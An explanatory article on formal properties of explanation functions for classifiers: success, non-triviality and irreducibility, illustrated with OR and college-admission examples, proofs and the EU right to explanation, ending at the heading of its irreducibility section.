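# Success, non-triviality and irreducibility: formal properties for judging functions that explain classifiers

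## Classifiers, explanation functions and the properties asked of them

Formal explainability is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which researchers treat the explanation of a decision as a mathematical object and prove theorems about it. The decisions are made by classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes. A bank's classifier, for example, may sort loan applications into "accept" and "reject". An explanation function takes a classifier and one of its decisions and returns the parts of the case that account for the decision, such as a low salary together with existing debts.

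Researchers have proposed many explanation functions, and two functions can explain the same decision differently. Scoring them on test data is one way to choose between them, but Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2022), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, thought scores were not enough. Some functions had done well on existing metrics, yet other researchers had found counter-intuitive results for LIME and Anchors, two of the most popular explanation tools. Amgoud and Ben-Naim instead defined exact properties that a reasonable explanation function could have and proved which functions have them. Three such properties are success (the function always returns some explanation), non-triviality (it never returns an empty one) and irreducibility (it never returns one with a removable part).

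### Features, instances and classifiers

A feature is an attribute of a case, such as a person's salary band or whether an animal lays eggs. Each feature has a domain, the set of two or more values it can take. A literal is a feature paired with one of its values. For example, (eggs, 1) means that an animal lays eggs, and (eggs, 0) means that it does not.

A partial assignment is a set of literals that gives each feature at most one value, so it may omit some or all features. An instance is a partial assignment that gives every feature a value. The feature space is the set of all possible instances. Four features with two values each give 2⁴ = 16 instances and 3⁴ = 81 partial assignments, because a partial assignment can set each feature to 0, set it to 1 or omit it.

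A partial assignment E fits an instance x when x contains every literal of E, written E ⊆ x. Assignments with fewer literals tend to fit more instances, and the empty set fits every instance.

A classifier is a function, written κ, that assigns each instance exactly one class from a finite set of two or more. Amgoud and Ben-Naim also assume that κ is surjective, meaning that it assigns every class to at least one instance. This excludes constant classifiers, which assign the same class to every instance. The assumption matters for non-triviality because, under a constant classifier, the empty set is enough to guarantee the class. Not every paper on the subject makes this assumption.

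### What an explanation function returns

An explanation function, or explainer, maps each question about a classifier to a set of explanations, each of which is a set of literals. The literals in an explanation are read jointly, so {(salary, low), (debts, yes)} refers to the combination of low salary and debts. The explanations are alternatives to one another, and each is a complete answer.

Because of the two layers, an explainer's output can be empty in two ways. Success rules out ∅, an outer set with no explanations, and non-triviality rules out {∅}, a set whose only explanation cites no features.

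One can ask why a classifier assigns a class in general ("why does this college admit people?") or why it assigned a class to one instance ("why did it admit this applicant?"). Explanations of the first kind are often called global and those of the second local. Amgoud and Ben-Naim worked with classes because they held that explaining a single decision amounts to justifying the class it received. Most later work concerns single decisions. The definitions carry over with small changes. Below, L(x) is the set of explanations that an explainer L returns for the classifier's decision on the instance x.

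### Sufficient reasons

The definitions so far put no limit on what an explanation may contain. The most studied candidate is the sufficient reason, a part of the instance that guarantees its class whatever values the other features take. Formally, E is a sufficient reason for the decision κ(x) when

- E ⊆ x, and
- for every instance y in the feature space, if E ⊆ y then κ(y) = κ(x).

A sufficient reason is minimal when it contains no smaller sufficient reason. Researchers also call sufficient reasons weak abductive explanations, and minimal ones abductive explanations or prime implicants, a term from logic.

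*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2023) illustrates the definition with a classifier that computes the logical OR of two features, f₁ and f₂, each with values 0 and 1. The class is 1 if at least one feature is 1.

| Instance (f₁, f₂) | Class |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 |

The instance (1, 1) has class 1 and four subsets, each of which can be checked against the table. The set {(f₁, 1)} is a sufficient reason because it fits only (1, 0) and (1, 1), which both have class 1. The set {(f₂, 1)} is also sufficient because it fits only (0, 1) and (1, 1), again both of class 1. The whole instance {(f₁, 1), (f₂, 1)} is sufficient because it fits only (1, 1). The empty set is not sufficient because it fits (0, 0), which has class 0. Of the three sufficient reasons, {(f₁, 1)} and {(f₂, 1)} are minimal, but the whole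 instance is not because it contains both of them.

For (1, 0), by contrast, the only minimal sufficient reason is {(f₁, 1)}, because f₂ = 0 does not help guarantee class 1. For (0, 0), the only sufficient reason is the complete instance, because the class could be 1 if either feature's value were left out.

Four rows are easy to check by hand, but fifty two-valued features give more than 10¹⁵ instances. Cooper and Amgoud recall that testing whether a given set is a sufficient reason is co-NP-complete, so no fast general method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Researchers are therefore interested in sample-based explanations, which a program checks only against a given set of instances.

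### The college admission classifier

A slightly larger example has served several papers. Amgoud and Ben-Naim took it from Adnan Darwiche and Auguste Hirth, who study sufficient reasons by logical methods. A college decides on applicants from four features with values 0 and 1: whether they passed the entrance exam (E), whether this is a first-time entrance (F), whether they have work experience (W) and whether their grade point average is good (GPA). Five rules fix the decision:

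1. If E = 1 and F = 0, admit.
2. If E = 1, F = 1 and W = 1, admit.
3. If E = 1, F = 1, W = 0 and GPA = 1, admit.
4. If E = 1, F = 1, W = 0 and GPA = 0, deny.
5. If E = 0, deny.

The rules cover all 16 instances without overlap, admitting 7 and denying 9. Together, they admit anyone who passed the exam and has at least one of F = 0, W = 1 or GPA = 1. The class "admit" therefore has three minimal sufficient reasons: {(E, 1), (F, 0)}, {(E, 1), (W, 1)} and {(E, 1), (GPA, 1)}. The class "deny" has two: {(E, 0)} and {(F, 1), (W, 0), (GPA, 0)}.

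Amgoud and Ben-Naim remark that the reasons for admission correspond to the preconditions of the rules. There are three of each, but the sets differ. The precondition of rule 2 contains (F, 1) to keep the rules from overlapping. An applicant with an exam pass and work experience is admitted whether or not this is a first-time entrance.

Consider an applicant with E = 1, F = 0, W = 1 and GPA = 0, whom the college admits. This decision has six sufficient reasons: (E, 1) together with (F, 0), (W, 1) or both, each with or without the idle literal (GPA, 0). Only {(E, 1), (F, 0)} and {(E, 1), (W, 1)} are minimal. An explainer that returns every sufficient reason therefore gives four more explanations than one that returns only the minimal ones, and those four only add literals that are not needed to guarantee admission.

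A literal is core to a class if every instance of the class contains it. In this classifier, everyone admitted has passed the exam, so (E, 1) is core to "admit". No literal is core to "deny", because the college rejects people for unrelated reasons.

### The three properties and their companions

Cooper and Amgoud state success, non-triviality and irreducibility for single decisions. The formulas below omit the constraints between features, which are the main topic of their paper.

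**Success.** Every question receives at least one explanation, so L(x) ≠ ∅ for every instance x. Amgoud and Ben-Naim justify this property by pointing to the people affected by a classifier's decisions, such as a customer whose loan application a bank has refused.

**Non-triviality.** The empty set is never an explanation: for every instance x, ∅ ∉ L(x). An empty explanation carries no information about the case.

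**Irreducibility** means that removing any one literal from an explanation leaves a set of literals that also fits some instance of another class. Formally, for every instance x, every E ∈ L(x) and every literal l ∈ E, there is an instance y with κ(y) ≠ κ(x) and E \ {l} ⊆ y, where E \ {l} is E without l. The property is meant to keep unnecessary information out of explanations.

On the OR classifier, {(f₁, 1), (f₂, 1)} is a reducible explanation of the decision on (1, 1), because removing (f₂, 1) leaves {(f₁, 1)}, which still fits only instances of class 1. The explanation {(f₁, 1)} is irreducible, because removing its one literal leaves the empty set, which fits (0, 0), an instance of class 0.

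None of the three properties follows from the other two, as some deliberately poor explainers show. An explainer that always returns ∅ fails success but satisfies non-triviality and irreducibility, since it returns no explanation that could be empty or reducible. One that always returns {∅} fails non-triviality but satisfies success, and it satisfies irreducibility because the empty set contains no literal to remove. One that returns only the whole instance satisfies success and non-triviality but fails irreducibility on the OR classifier at (1, 1).

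Even together, the three properties do not guarantee a good explanation. Suppose an explainer answers every question about the OR classifier with the single explanation {(f₁, 0)}. It satisfies success because it always answers, non-triviality because its answer is never empty, and irreducibility because removing the one literal leaves the empty set, which fits instances of both classes. But the explanation is false of the instance (1, 1). It is true of (0, 1) but does not guarantee that instance's class, since (0, 0) also has f₁ = 0 and belongs to the other class.

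Two companion properties, feasibility and validity, close these gaps. Feasibility requires every explanation E of a decision on an instance x to be part of that instance (E ⊆ x), and every explanation of a class to be part of some instance of that class. Validity requires every instance in the data considered that contains the explanation to have the class being explained. When the data are the whole feature space, an explanation function satisfies both properties exactly when every explanation it gives is a sufficient reason.

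An explanation function is coherent if the explanations it gives for different classes can never both fit the same possible instance. Cooper and Amgoud's example is a classifier that sorts animals into mammals and non-mammals. Suppose the function explains why the mouse is classed as a mammal by {(milk, 1)}, meaning that it feeds its young milk, and why the eagle is classed as a non-mammal by {(eggs, 1)}, meaning that it lays eggs. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, but the platypus does both, so it fits two explanations that point to opposite classes. At least one of them therefore doesn't guarantee its class, and if the classifier correctly labels the platypus a mammal, the explanation about eggs is the one that fails.

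### What "axiom" means here

Most papers in this field call such properties axioms. Amgoud and Ben-Naim gloss the word as "desirable properties", and a particular explainer may satisfy or violate them. This sense is weaker than the usual one, in which an axiom is a self-evident truth from which other truths follow.

No explainer can satisfy all ten properties on their list, so the ten cannot all be self-evident truths, though one can coherently find each of them attractive and choose among them. For example, coreness allows only core literals in explanations, while exhaustivity requires every relevant literal to appear in some explanation. A literal is relevant to a class if changing that one feature can take some instance out of the class. In the admission example, (GPA, 1) is relevant to "admit" because an applicant with E = 1, F = 1 and W = 0 is admitted with a good average and denied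 without one. It is not core, because other applicants are admitted with a poor average. Exhaustivity therefore requires some explanation of "admit" to include (GPA, 1), but coreness rules out any explanation that does.

Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, write that axioms of this kind reveal the assumptions behind an explainer, allow explainers to be compared and help identify kinds that nobody has built yet. The strongest result one can hope for is a representation theorem, which shows that exactly one function, or one family of functions, satisfies a given set of properties.

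Some properties follow from others. For example, success, feasibility and coherence together imply validity. Suppose an explanation E of one decision also fits an instance y of another class in the data. Then y has an explanation E′ by success, and E′ is part of y by feasibility. So E and E′ both fit y, which coherence forbids. Amgoud and colleagues still list validity because the list is meant to distinguish explainers, and an explainer may have validity while lacking one of the properties that imply it.

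### Where the properties come from

The three properties were introduced at different times. In *Non-Monotonic Explanation Functions*, Amgoud (2021) examined only coherence and monotony, which requires that an explanation still hold when new instances are added to the data. Amgoud treated the existence of explanations only in a minor proposition about two particular functions. The paper also proposed a cautious new function that discards conflicting explanations and sometimes leaves none. Amgoud conceded in closing that this might be a great weakness, since a user would always expect an explanation. The success property makes that expectation a formal requirement.

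Two months later, Amgoud's talk *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers* (2021) listed seven properties, including "Non-emptyness", which is success under another name, and "Non-Triviality". In the talk, minimality was still part of the definition of an explanation rather than a property to test for. By March 2022, the slides for *Explaining Explanation* (Amgoud and Lorini, 2022) used the name "Success". Amgoud and Ben-Naim published all three properties that year for explanations of classes, calling non-triviality "explainability". Cooper and Amgoud then adapted them to single decisions in a paper for the 2023 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, which uses the present names for all three.

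Two later papers apply some of these properties to other kinds of explanation, but neither includes all three of success, non-triviality and irreducibility. Amgoud and colleagues (2024) study explanations computed from samples. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, study counterfactuals, which explain how a decision could have been different.

| Work | What it explains | Success | Non-triviality | Irreducibility |
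|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amgoud, talk of 2021 | single decisions and classes | "Non-emptyness" | listed | not listed |
| Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2022 | classes | listed | "Explainability" | listed |
| Cooper and Amgoud, 2023 | single decisions | listed | listed | listed |
| Amgoud and colleagues, 2024 | single decisions, from a sample | listed | not listed | two versions |
| Amgoud and Cooper, 2026 | how to change a decision | listed | listed | not listed |

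Most of this work comes from one group in Toulouse. Leila Amgoud, a researcher at the computer science institute IRIT, wrote or co-wrote every item in the table, and her co-authors Jonathan Ben-Naim, Martin Cooper and Salim Debbaoui also work there. The group took the idea of sufficient reasons from earlier work by Darwiche, Alexey Ignatiev, Joao Marques-Silva and others. Amgoud and Ben-Naim also credit Lior Wolf, Tomer Galanti and Tamir Hazan with proposing some earlier axioms, in 2019, for explainers of single decisions. Anyone can check the proofs, so the narrow authorship does not weaken the theorems. It matters more for the choice of properties, because deciding which ones are desirable is a judgement, and so far a few people who often write together have largely made it.

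## Success: every question receives an explanation

For single decisions, success means that L(x) is never empty. For classes, it means that L(c), the set of explanations that a class explainer L returns for a class c, is nonempty for every class c of every classifier. An explainer violates success if it returns no explanation in even one case, however unusual.

The condition for classes is much weaker than the one for instances, though the two look alike. A class explainer needs only one explanation per class, and that explanation need not apply to every instance in the class.

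### Success for classes and representativity

Suppose a class explainer returns one explanation for each class of the college admission classifier: {(E, 1), (F, 0)} for "admit" and {(E, 0)} for "deny". Both are minimal sufficient reasons. But {(E, 0)} fits only eight of the nine instances that the college denies. The ninth is an applicant who passed the exam and has F = 1, W = 0 and GPA = 0. If the college tells this applicant that it rejects people who fail the exam, the applicant learns nothing about their own rejection. The explanation for "admit" fits only four of the seven instances that the college admits.

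Amgoud and Ben-Naim define a stronger property, representativity, which requires every instance of a class to contain at least one of the explanations given for that class. Formally, for every class c and every instance x with κ(x) = c, there is an E ∈ L(c) with E ⊆ x. In the example, the explainer would have to add an explanation of "deny" that fits the ninth applicant, such as {(F, 1), (W, 0), (GPA, 0)}.

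Representativity implies success. Every class c has at least one instance x, because classifiers are surjective in this setting. By representativity, x contains some E ∈ L(c), so L(c) is not empty.

The converse fails, as the example shows. Amgoud and Ben-Naim prove that it also fails for explainers that compute minimal reasons from a sample. Suppose the sample holds two applicants who both have F = 0, W = 1 and GPA = 1. One passed the exam and was admitted, and the other failed it and was denied. Only the exam result distinguishes them, so the explainer returns {(E, 1)} for "admit" and {(E, 0)} for "deny". Again, no explanation of "deny" fits the applicant who passes the exam but is rejected. Such explainers guarantee only that each instance in the sample contains an explanation of its class.

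Any class explainer can be turned into an explainer of single decisions by keeping, for each instance x, only the explanations of x's class that are part of x. The resulting explainer satisfies success exactly when the class explainer satisfies representativity.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim also want class explanations to be enough to reproduce the classifier's predictions, including on unseen cases. Representativity alone is not enough for this. An explainer that returns {∅} for every class satisfies representativity, since the empty set is part of every instance, but one cannot recover a prediction from its explanations. Coherence requires that explanations of different classes never fit the same instance. With both properties, each instance contains explanations of its own class and no other, so one can read the prediction from them.

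### Why a minimal sufficient reason always exists

Every decision κ(x) has at least one minimal sufficient reason. Amgoud and colleagues prove this in a line, which breaks down into three steps:

1. The whole instance x is a sufficient reason. It is part of itself, so x ⊆ x. If x also fits an instance y, then y contains every literal of x. Both give each feature exactly one value, so y = x and κ(y) = κ(x).
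2. With n features, x has n literals and therefore 2ⁿ subsets. The sufficient reasons for κ(x) are among these subsets, so there are finitely many of them, and by step 1 there is at least one.
3. Let E be a sufficient reason with as few literals as possible. Any smaller set inside E has fewer literals, so it cannot be sufficient. Hence E is minimal.

An explainer that returns all minimal sufficient reasons satisfies success, and so does one that returns all sufficient reasons. The corresponding class explainers satisfy representativity, because every instance of a class contains a minimal sufficient reason for that class.

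One can also construct a minimal sufficient reason directly. Cooper and Amgoud describe a standard procedure that starts from the whole instance, tries to delete each literal in turn, and deletes it only if the remaining set is still sufficient. Take the applicant with E = 1, F = 0, W = 1 and GPA = 0, whom the college admits:

- Without (E, 1), the set also fits applicants who failed the exam, so (E, 1) stays.
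- Without (F, 0), the set still guarantees admission, so (F, 0) goes.
- Without (W, 1), the remaining set {(E, 1), (GPA, 0)} fits the rejected applicant with F = 1 and W = 0, so (W, 1) stays.
- Without (GPA, 0), the set still guarantees admission, so (GPA, 0) goes.

The result is {(E, 1), (W, 1)}. Checking the literals in the opposite order would delete (GPA, 0) and (W, 1) and leave {(E, 1), (F, 0)}. A single pass is enough in either order. Later deletions only shrink the set, and a smaller set fits at least as many instances, so a literal that had to stay at one point still has to stay at the end.

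The proof works only if there are finitely many features, though each feature may have infinitely many values. Suppose there were infinitely many two-valued features, and κ assigned class 1 exactly when infinitely many of them equalled 1. For the instance in which every feature equals 1, a subset of the literals is sufficient exactly when it is infinite. Removing one literal from an infinite set leaves it infinite, so no sufficient reason is minimal.

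The proof also needs κ to be a function, with one class for each combination of feature values. Historical records may fail this condition. If a bank once accepted one applicant and refused another with identical recorded features, even all of an applicant's recorded features together do not guarantee the outcome, so those two decisions have no sufficient reason. The proof for single decisions does not need κ to be surjective. If the classifier is constant, the only minimal sufficient reason is the empty set, and success still holds.

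### Explainers that satisfy success without explaining anything

An explainer can satisfy success by returning L(x) = {x} for every x, because the whole instance is always sufficient. A rejected applicant who asked why would receive only their own application. Amgoud and colleagues call this function the trivial explainer. It satisfies six of their ten axioms, including feasibility, validity and coherence, but they call it "definitely not useful for users".

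Sometimes the whole instance is the right answer. For example, suppose a classifier assigns class 1 when exactly one of two binary features equals 1, and class 0 otherwise. Changing either feature always changes the class, so each instance is its own only sufficient reason. The trivial explainer, which always returns the whole instance, is uninformative because its answer for a given instance is the same whatever the classifier does. An explainer that always returns {∅} also satisfies success, and its answer doesn't depend on the instance either.

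An explainer that fails success is therefore easy to repair. If it returns nothing for some instances, we can make it return {x} in those cases. The repaired explainer satisfies success, and it keeps feasibility and validity if it had them before. So success is useful only in combination with properties that restrict what an explanation may contain.

Success also places no limit on computing time. It concerns the mathematical function, and a program that implements the function may run out of time before it produces an answer. Finding a sufficient reason is immediate, since the instance itself is one, but finding a minimal one is slow. The deletion procedure holds a sufficient set at every stage, so a program that stops early can still return a correct explanation, though perhaps one with superfluous literals.

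Success also does not ensure that people can use an explanation to change the decision. An applicant with E = 0, F = 1, W = 0 and GPA = 0 might receive only {(E, 0)}, which is a minimal sufficient reason for the rejection. If the applicant then retakes the exam and passes, the college still rejects them, because {(F, 1), (W, 0), (GPA, 0)} is also sufficient for "deny".

### The argument for requiring success

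The case for success starts from the people whom decisions affect. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. An organisation that uses a classifier owes an explanation to each person affected by its decisions.
2. The organisation relies on an explanation function to provide it.
3. If the function returns nothing for some decision, the person concerned receives no explanation.
4. So a function that sometimes returns nothing is unfit for the purpose.

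The duty to explain has support outside computer science. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that consumers "must always have the right to receive meaningful explanations" of AI-driven decisions that affect them individually. BEUC's reason is that people who do not know why an algorithm turned them down for credit, insurance or a job cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision.

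Researchers on formal explanations often describe the duty to explain as a legal one. Cooper and Amgoud write that a user "may even have a legal right" to an explanation. Amgoud and colleagues go further and cite the law as the reason to keep success when that property conflicts with others.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains a right to explanation in Article 86. As AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The explanations must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Several conditions apply:

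- The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system in one of the areas that the Act's Annex III lists. Critical infrastructure is on the list, but Article 86 excludes it.
- The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree.
- The person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- Other EU or national law may restrict the right, and Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

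It is unclear when people can first invoke the right in Article 86. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act as a whole applies from 2 August 2026, and lawmakers did not postpone Article 86. But they did postpone the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the date for those rules, which cover areas such as education, employment and essential services. Article 86 therefore formally applies before the rules that define the high-risk category it refers to. One could argue that people can already invoke the right, because Annex III itself names the systems, or that the right has no practical effect until December 2027.

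The older right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. According to an AlgoSoc opinion piece, Article 86 matters only where GDPR Articles 15(1)(h) and 22(1) give a person no right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice interpreted Article 15(1)(h) on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court added that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

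Neither the Act nor the judgment requires formal success. Success covers every instance in the feature space, including approvals and combinations of values that no real person has. A bank whose explainer returned nothing for approved loans would violate success, but that alone would not breach Article 86. Satisfying success does not ensure compliance either. An explainer could satisfy it by returning {∅}, which is not a clear and meaningful explanation, or by returning an applicant's whole file, which would hardly identify the main elements of a decision.

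The duty to explain also falls on an organisation, which can use several functions or have an employee write the explanation. So a person may still receive an explanation when one function returns nothing.

The law does support a narrower requirement, that the organisation must have something meaningful to tell anyone harmed by a covered decision. This is a reason to want success for refusals, but equally to want explanations that are short and not empty. Amgoud and colleagues would give up irreducibility before success, and the legal texts do not clearly favour that choice.

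### When "none exists" is the correct answer

Success also arguably shouldn't be required of every explainer, because the kind of explanation an explainer looks for may not exist. For example, the applicants the college rejects have no single feature value in common, which means that "deny" has no core literal. An explainer that looks for non-empty sets of core literals must therefore return either nothing or something false for "deny".

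An empty output can have other causes. Amgoud's 2021 cautious function sometimes discards every candidate explanation. A program may also return nothing because it ran out of time. All these cases violate success, although "none exists" is true only in the first. A user who receives an empty set cannot tell which case applies, so an explainer that violates success should at least report why it returned nothing.

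Whether to require success makes little practical difference when the explanations are sufficient reasons. Every decision of a classifier with finitely many features provably has a sufficient reason, so an explainer that returns nothing has failed to find or report one. For kinds of explanation without such a proof, requiring success can exclude a function whose answers are all correct, because "none exists" may be a correct answer.

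## Non-triviality: the empty set is not an explanation

Non-triviality requires that ∅ ∉ L(x) for every instance x. Amgoud and Ben-Naim define a reason as any set of literals, "which may be the emptyset", and forbid the empty set through a separate property. One can therefore ask which explainers satisfy the property and whether it is a good one.

### An empty output and an empty explanation

The phrase "returns the empty set" can mean either that L(x) = ∅, which violates success, or that L(x) = {∅}, which violates non-triviality. In code, `[]` has length 0 and `[[]]` has length 1, so a program that only checks whether the output is non-empty will accept {∅}.

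Amgoud and colleagues mention a "trivial explainer which returns the empty set for each question". They must mean that it returns no explanations, rather than the empty set as an explanation, because their explainer fails success. It still satisfies seven of their ten axioms, including validity and coherence, because it returns no explanation that could violate them. It satisfies non-triviality for the same reason.

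Amgoud and Ben-Naim define three explainers that show both kinds of emptiness. All three explain a class by its core literals. In the college example, "admit" has one core literal, (E, 1), and "deny" has none.

| What the explainer returns | Output for "admit" | Output for "deny" |
|---|---|---|
| every set of core literals | {∅, {(E, 1)}} | {∅} |
| the largest set of core literals | {{(E, 1)}} | {∅} |
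| the smallest non-empty sets of core literals | {{(E, 1)}} | ∅ |

One empty explanation is enough to violate non-triviality, so the explainer that returns every set violates it even for "admit", where it also returns a non-empty explanation. The explainer that returns the largest set violates it only for "deny". The explainer that returns the smallest non-empty sets satisfies non-triviality, but it violates success because it returns nothing for "deny". No explainer limited to core literals can satisfy both properties.

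We can make any explainer non-trivial by deleting ∅ from its outputs. But if ∅ was the only explanation in an output, that output changes from {∅} to ∅, and the explainer no longer satisfies success.

### The proof for sufficient reasons

Sufficient reasons are never empty, provided that the classifier assigns at least two classes. If ∅ were a sufficient reason for some decision κ(x), every input would be assigned the class κ(x), because every input agrees with x on the empty set of features. The classifier would then assign only one class, which contradicts the assumption.

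1. The empty set fits every instance y, because it has no literal that y could lack.
2. A sufficient reason guarantees the class of every instance it fits, so κ(y) = κ(x) for every y.
3. The classifier then assigns only one class, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof depends entirely on that assumption. The empty set guarantees the class, and is therefore a sufficient reason, exactly when the classifier is constant.

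Cooper and Amgoud prove the property in the same way, assuming that κ is surjective and that there are at least two classes. The proof only needs κ to assign at least two different classes, so it also works for a classifier that could assign three classes but only ever assigns two, which is not surjective. They assume surjectivity only in the proof and don't mention it in their definition of a classifier. A reader who looks only at their summary table, where all eleven kinds of explanation satisfy non-triviality, could easily miss the condition.

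If an explainer satisfies non-triviality, so does any explainer that returns only some of its explanations, since removing explanations cannot add an empty one. The proof of non-triviality for all sufficient reasons therefore also covers the minimal ones. An explainer that satisfies success still does so if it returns additional explanations.

Counterfactual explainers satisfy non-triviality without the two-class assumption. Amgoud and Cooper show that requiring a counterfactual to change the decision is enough. An empty counterfactual changes no feature, so the instance keeps its class. If the classifier is constant, no change to the instance alters the decision, so the explainer returns ∅ rather than {∅}.

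### When only one class occurs

An explainer may check explanations against the whole feature space, the instances that satisfy some constraints, or a sample. If all the instances it checks have the same class as x, then ∅ is sufficient relative to them. It is also the only minimal sufficient reason, because it is a subset of every other set.

The simplest case is a constant classifier. If the college admitted everyone, all 16 subsets of an application would be sufficient reasons. The deletion procedure would remove all four literals, in whatever order it tried them, and leave ∅.

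Constraints can have the same effect on a classifier that uses both classes. Suppose the college keeps its usual rules, but only people who have passed the exam and have work experience can apply. Only four instances are then possible, and the college admits all of them. Cooper and Amgoud check explanations only against possible instances, so ∅ is sufficient here. Their conditions on constraints guarantee that at least one instance is possible, but the possible instances may all belong to one class. Their proof therefore also assumes that κ is surjective on the possible instances.

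A sample can lack a class by chance. Suppose a classifier flags one card payment in 10,000 as fraud. A random sample of 1,000 payments then has about a 90% chance of containing no flagged payment. If it contains none, ∅ is sufficient for "not flagged" relative to the sample. The same can happen when an explainer checks only instances close to x.

Both Amgoud and Ben-Naim and Cooper and Amgoud rule this case out by requiring the sample to contain an instance of every class. Amgoud and colleagues drop the requirement in their 2024 paper on samples. They allow any sample that contains x, even one containing only x, and don't assume that the classifier is surjective. They also leave non-triviality off their list of axioms. On a one-class sample, their explainer for minimal sample-based explanations returns {∅} and still has every property they prove for it.

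The omission makes no difference when the sample contains two classes. The empty set then fits an instance of another class, which violates validity, and all the explainers they study satisfy validity. One of their proofs uses this argument to rule out ∅ as one of four candidate explanations for an instance.

Success, non-triviality and irreducibility cannot all hold when only one class occurs, so having all three requires the two-class assumption. Success guarantees that the decision on x has an explanation E, and non-triviality guarantees that E contains some literal l. Irreducibility then requires an instance of another class that contains E \ {l}, but no such instance exists. With only one class, an explainer therefore has to return nothing, {∅}, or something with a removable part, such as the whole instance.

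### Non-triviality from success and coherence

When two classes occur, non-triviality also follows from success and coherence, even for explanations that are not sufficient reasons. Suppose an explainer has both properties but ∅ ∈ L(x).

1. Choose an instance x′ with κ(x′) ≠ κ(x). By success, there is an explanation E′ ∈ L(x′).
2. E′ gives each feature at most one value, so we can fill in the missing features to obtain an instance z that E′ fits.
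3. The empty set fits z as well. Explanations of two different classes then fit the same instance, which coherence forbids.

With constraints, the argument also needs feasibility, because coherence concerns only possible instances and z might be impossible. Feasibility makes E′ part of x′, so we can take z to be x′ itself. Without feasibility, an explainer can satisfy success and coherence but not non-triviality. For example, Cooper and Amgoud discuss a classifier with features for gender and pregnancy, under the constraint that only women can be pregnant. An explainer for this classifier could return ∅ for every decision of one class and the impossible combination "male and pregnant" for every decision of the other.

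Amgoud and Ben-Naim state a similar result for explanations of classes, deriving exhaustivity and non-triviality from feasibility, coherence and representativity. Non-triviality follows from representativity and coherence alone, because representativity already provides an explanation E′ that is part of x′.

The result also gives a quick test for incoherence. If an explainer answers every question about a two-class classifier and one of its explanations is empty, some of them conflict. For example, the explainer that returns the largest set of core literals gives {(E, 1)} for "admit" and ∅ for "deny". These conflict because both fit every applicant the college admits.

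### Does an empty explanation inform?

These papers justify non-triviality on the grounds that empty explanations are uninformative. Amgoud and Ben-Naim say only that an empty explanation "is not recommended", although their formal property forbids it.

One can object that an empty sufficient reason is informative, because it means the classifier assigns this class whatever the features are. Someone refused by a bank would learn a lot from hearing that the bank's system refuses everyone.

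In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give a test that makes the objection more precise. They start from all the functions that a user considers possible, keep those that agree with the prediction, and ask whether the explanation excludes any of those that remain. If it excludes none, they call it trivial, a different sense of the word from that in "non-triviality". They work with functions on numerical data, but the test is easy to apply to the college by counting. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort its 16 possible applicants into "admit" and "deny". Suppose an applicant who passed the exam and has work experience knows only that the college admitted them, and then receives one sufficient reason.

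| What the applicant knows | Classifiers still possible |
|---|---|
| the decision alone | 32,768 |
| the whole application is sufficient | 32,768 |
| {(E, 1), (W, 1)} is sufficient | 4,096 |
| ∅ is sufficient | 1 |

The empty set is a sufficient reason only if the classifier admits everyone. It therefore excludes every other classifier, which makes it the most informative sufficient reason by this measure. The whole application satisfies non-triviality but excludes no classifiers.

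If the user already knows that the classifier assigns two classes, the one remaining classifier is impossible too. An empty sufficient reason is then false rather than uninformative. This is a better argument for non-triviality than the one the papers give, but it makes the property follow from validity.

The empty set is indeed uninformative for some other kinds of explanation. If an explanation means only that its literals are core to the class, then ∅ would leave all 32,768 classifiers possible, since the empty set is part of every instance of every class.

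What an explanation conveys also depends on what the user knows about the explainer. Suppose the explainer returns the whole application. If the applicant knows that it returns only minimal sufficient reasons, they can infer that changing any one of the four features would lead to a rejection. This fixes the class of four more applicants and leaves 2¹¹ = 2,048 classifiers. Without that knowledge, the explanation tells the applicant nothing new. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a paper on the rule-based explanations called anchors, makes the same point about rules so specific that only the explained example meets them, calling them perfectly precise "yet useless".

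A long explanation can satisfy non-triviality and still give the user almost no information. Amgoud and colleagues tried one of their explainers on a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features each. Its explanation of why the antelope is a mammal has 14 literals, including that the antelope has no feathers and is not venomous. They concede that an explanation of this size is "not very informative for the user".

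A defender of non-triviality could reply that people ask for explanations to learn which factors mattered, and the empty set contains none. Amgoud and Ben-Naim cite cognitive science research that found people expect an explanation to give the key factors behind an outcome. But under a constant classifier no factor mattered, so naming one would mislead. If a bank that refuses everyone gave {(debts, yes)} as the explanation for a refusal, the explanation would be valid, but the customer might pay off the debts, apply again and be refused again.

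Non-triviality is easier to defend when the explainer checks only a sample. In the card payment example, ∅ would suggest that the classifier never flags a payment, when the sample merely contained no flagged ones. But a non-empty explanation from the same sample would be no better supported, because the sample contains nothing that could refute it. Forbidding ∅ would therefore hide the problem rather than solve it. The explainer would be more useful if it reported that every instance it checked had the same class and identified those instances.

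## Irreducibility: no part can be removed

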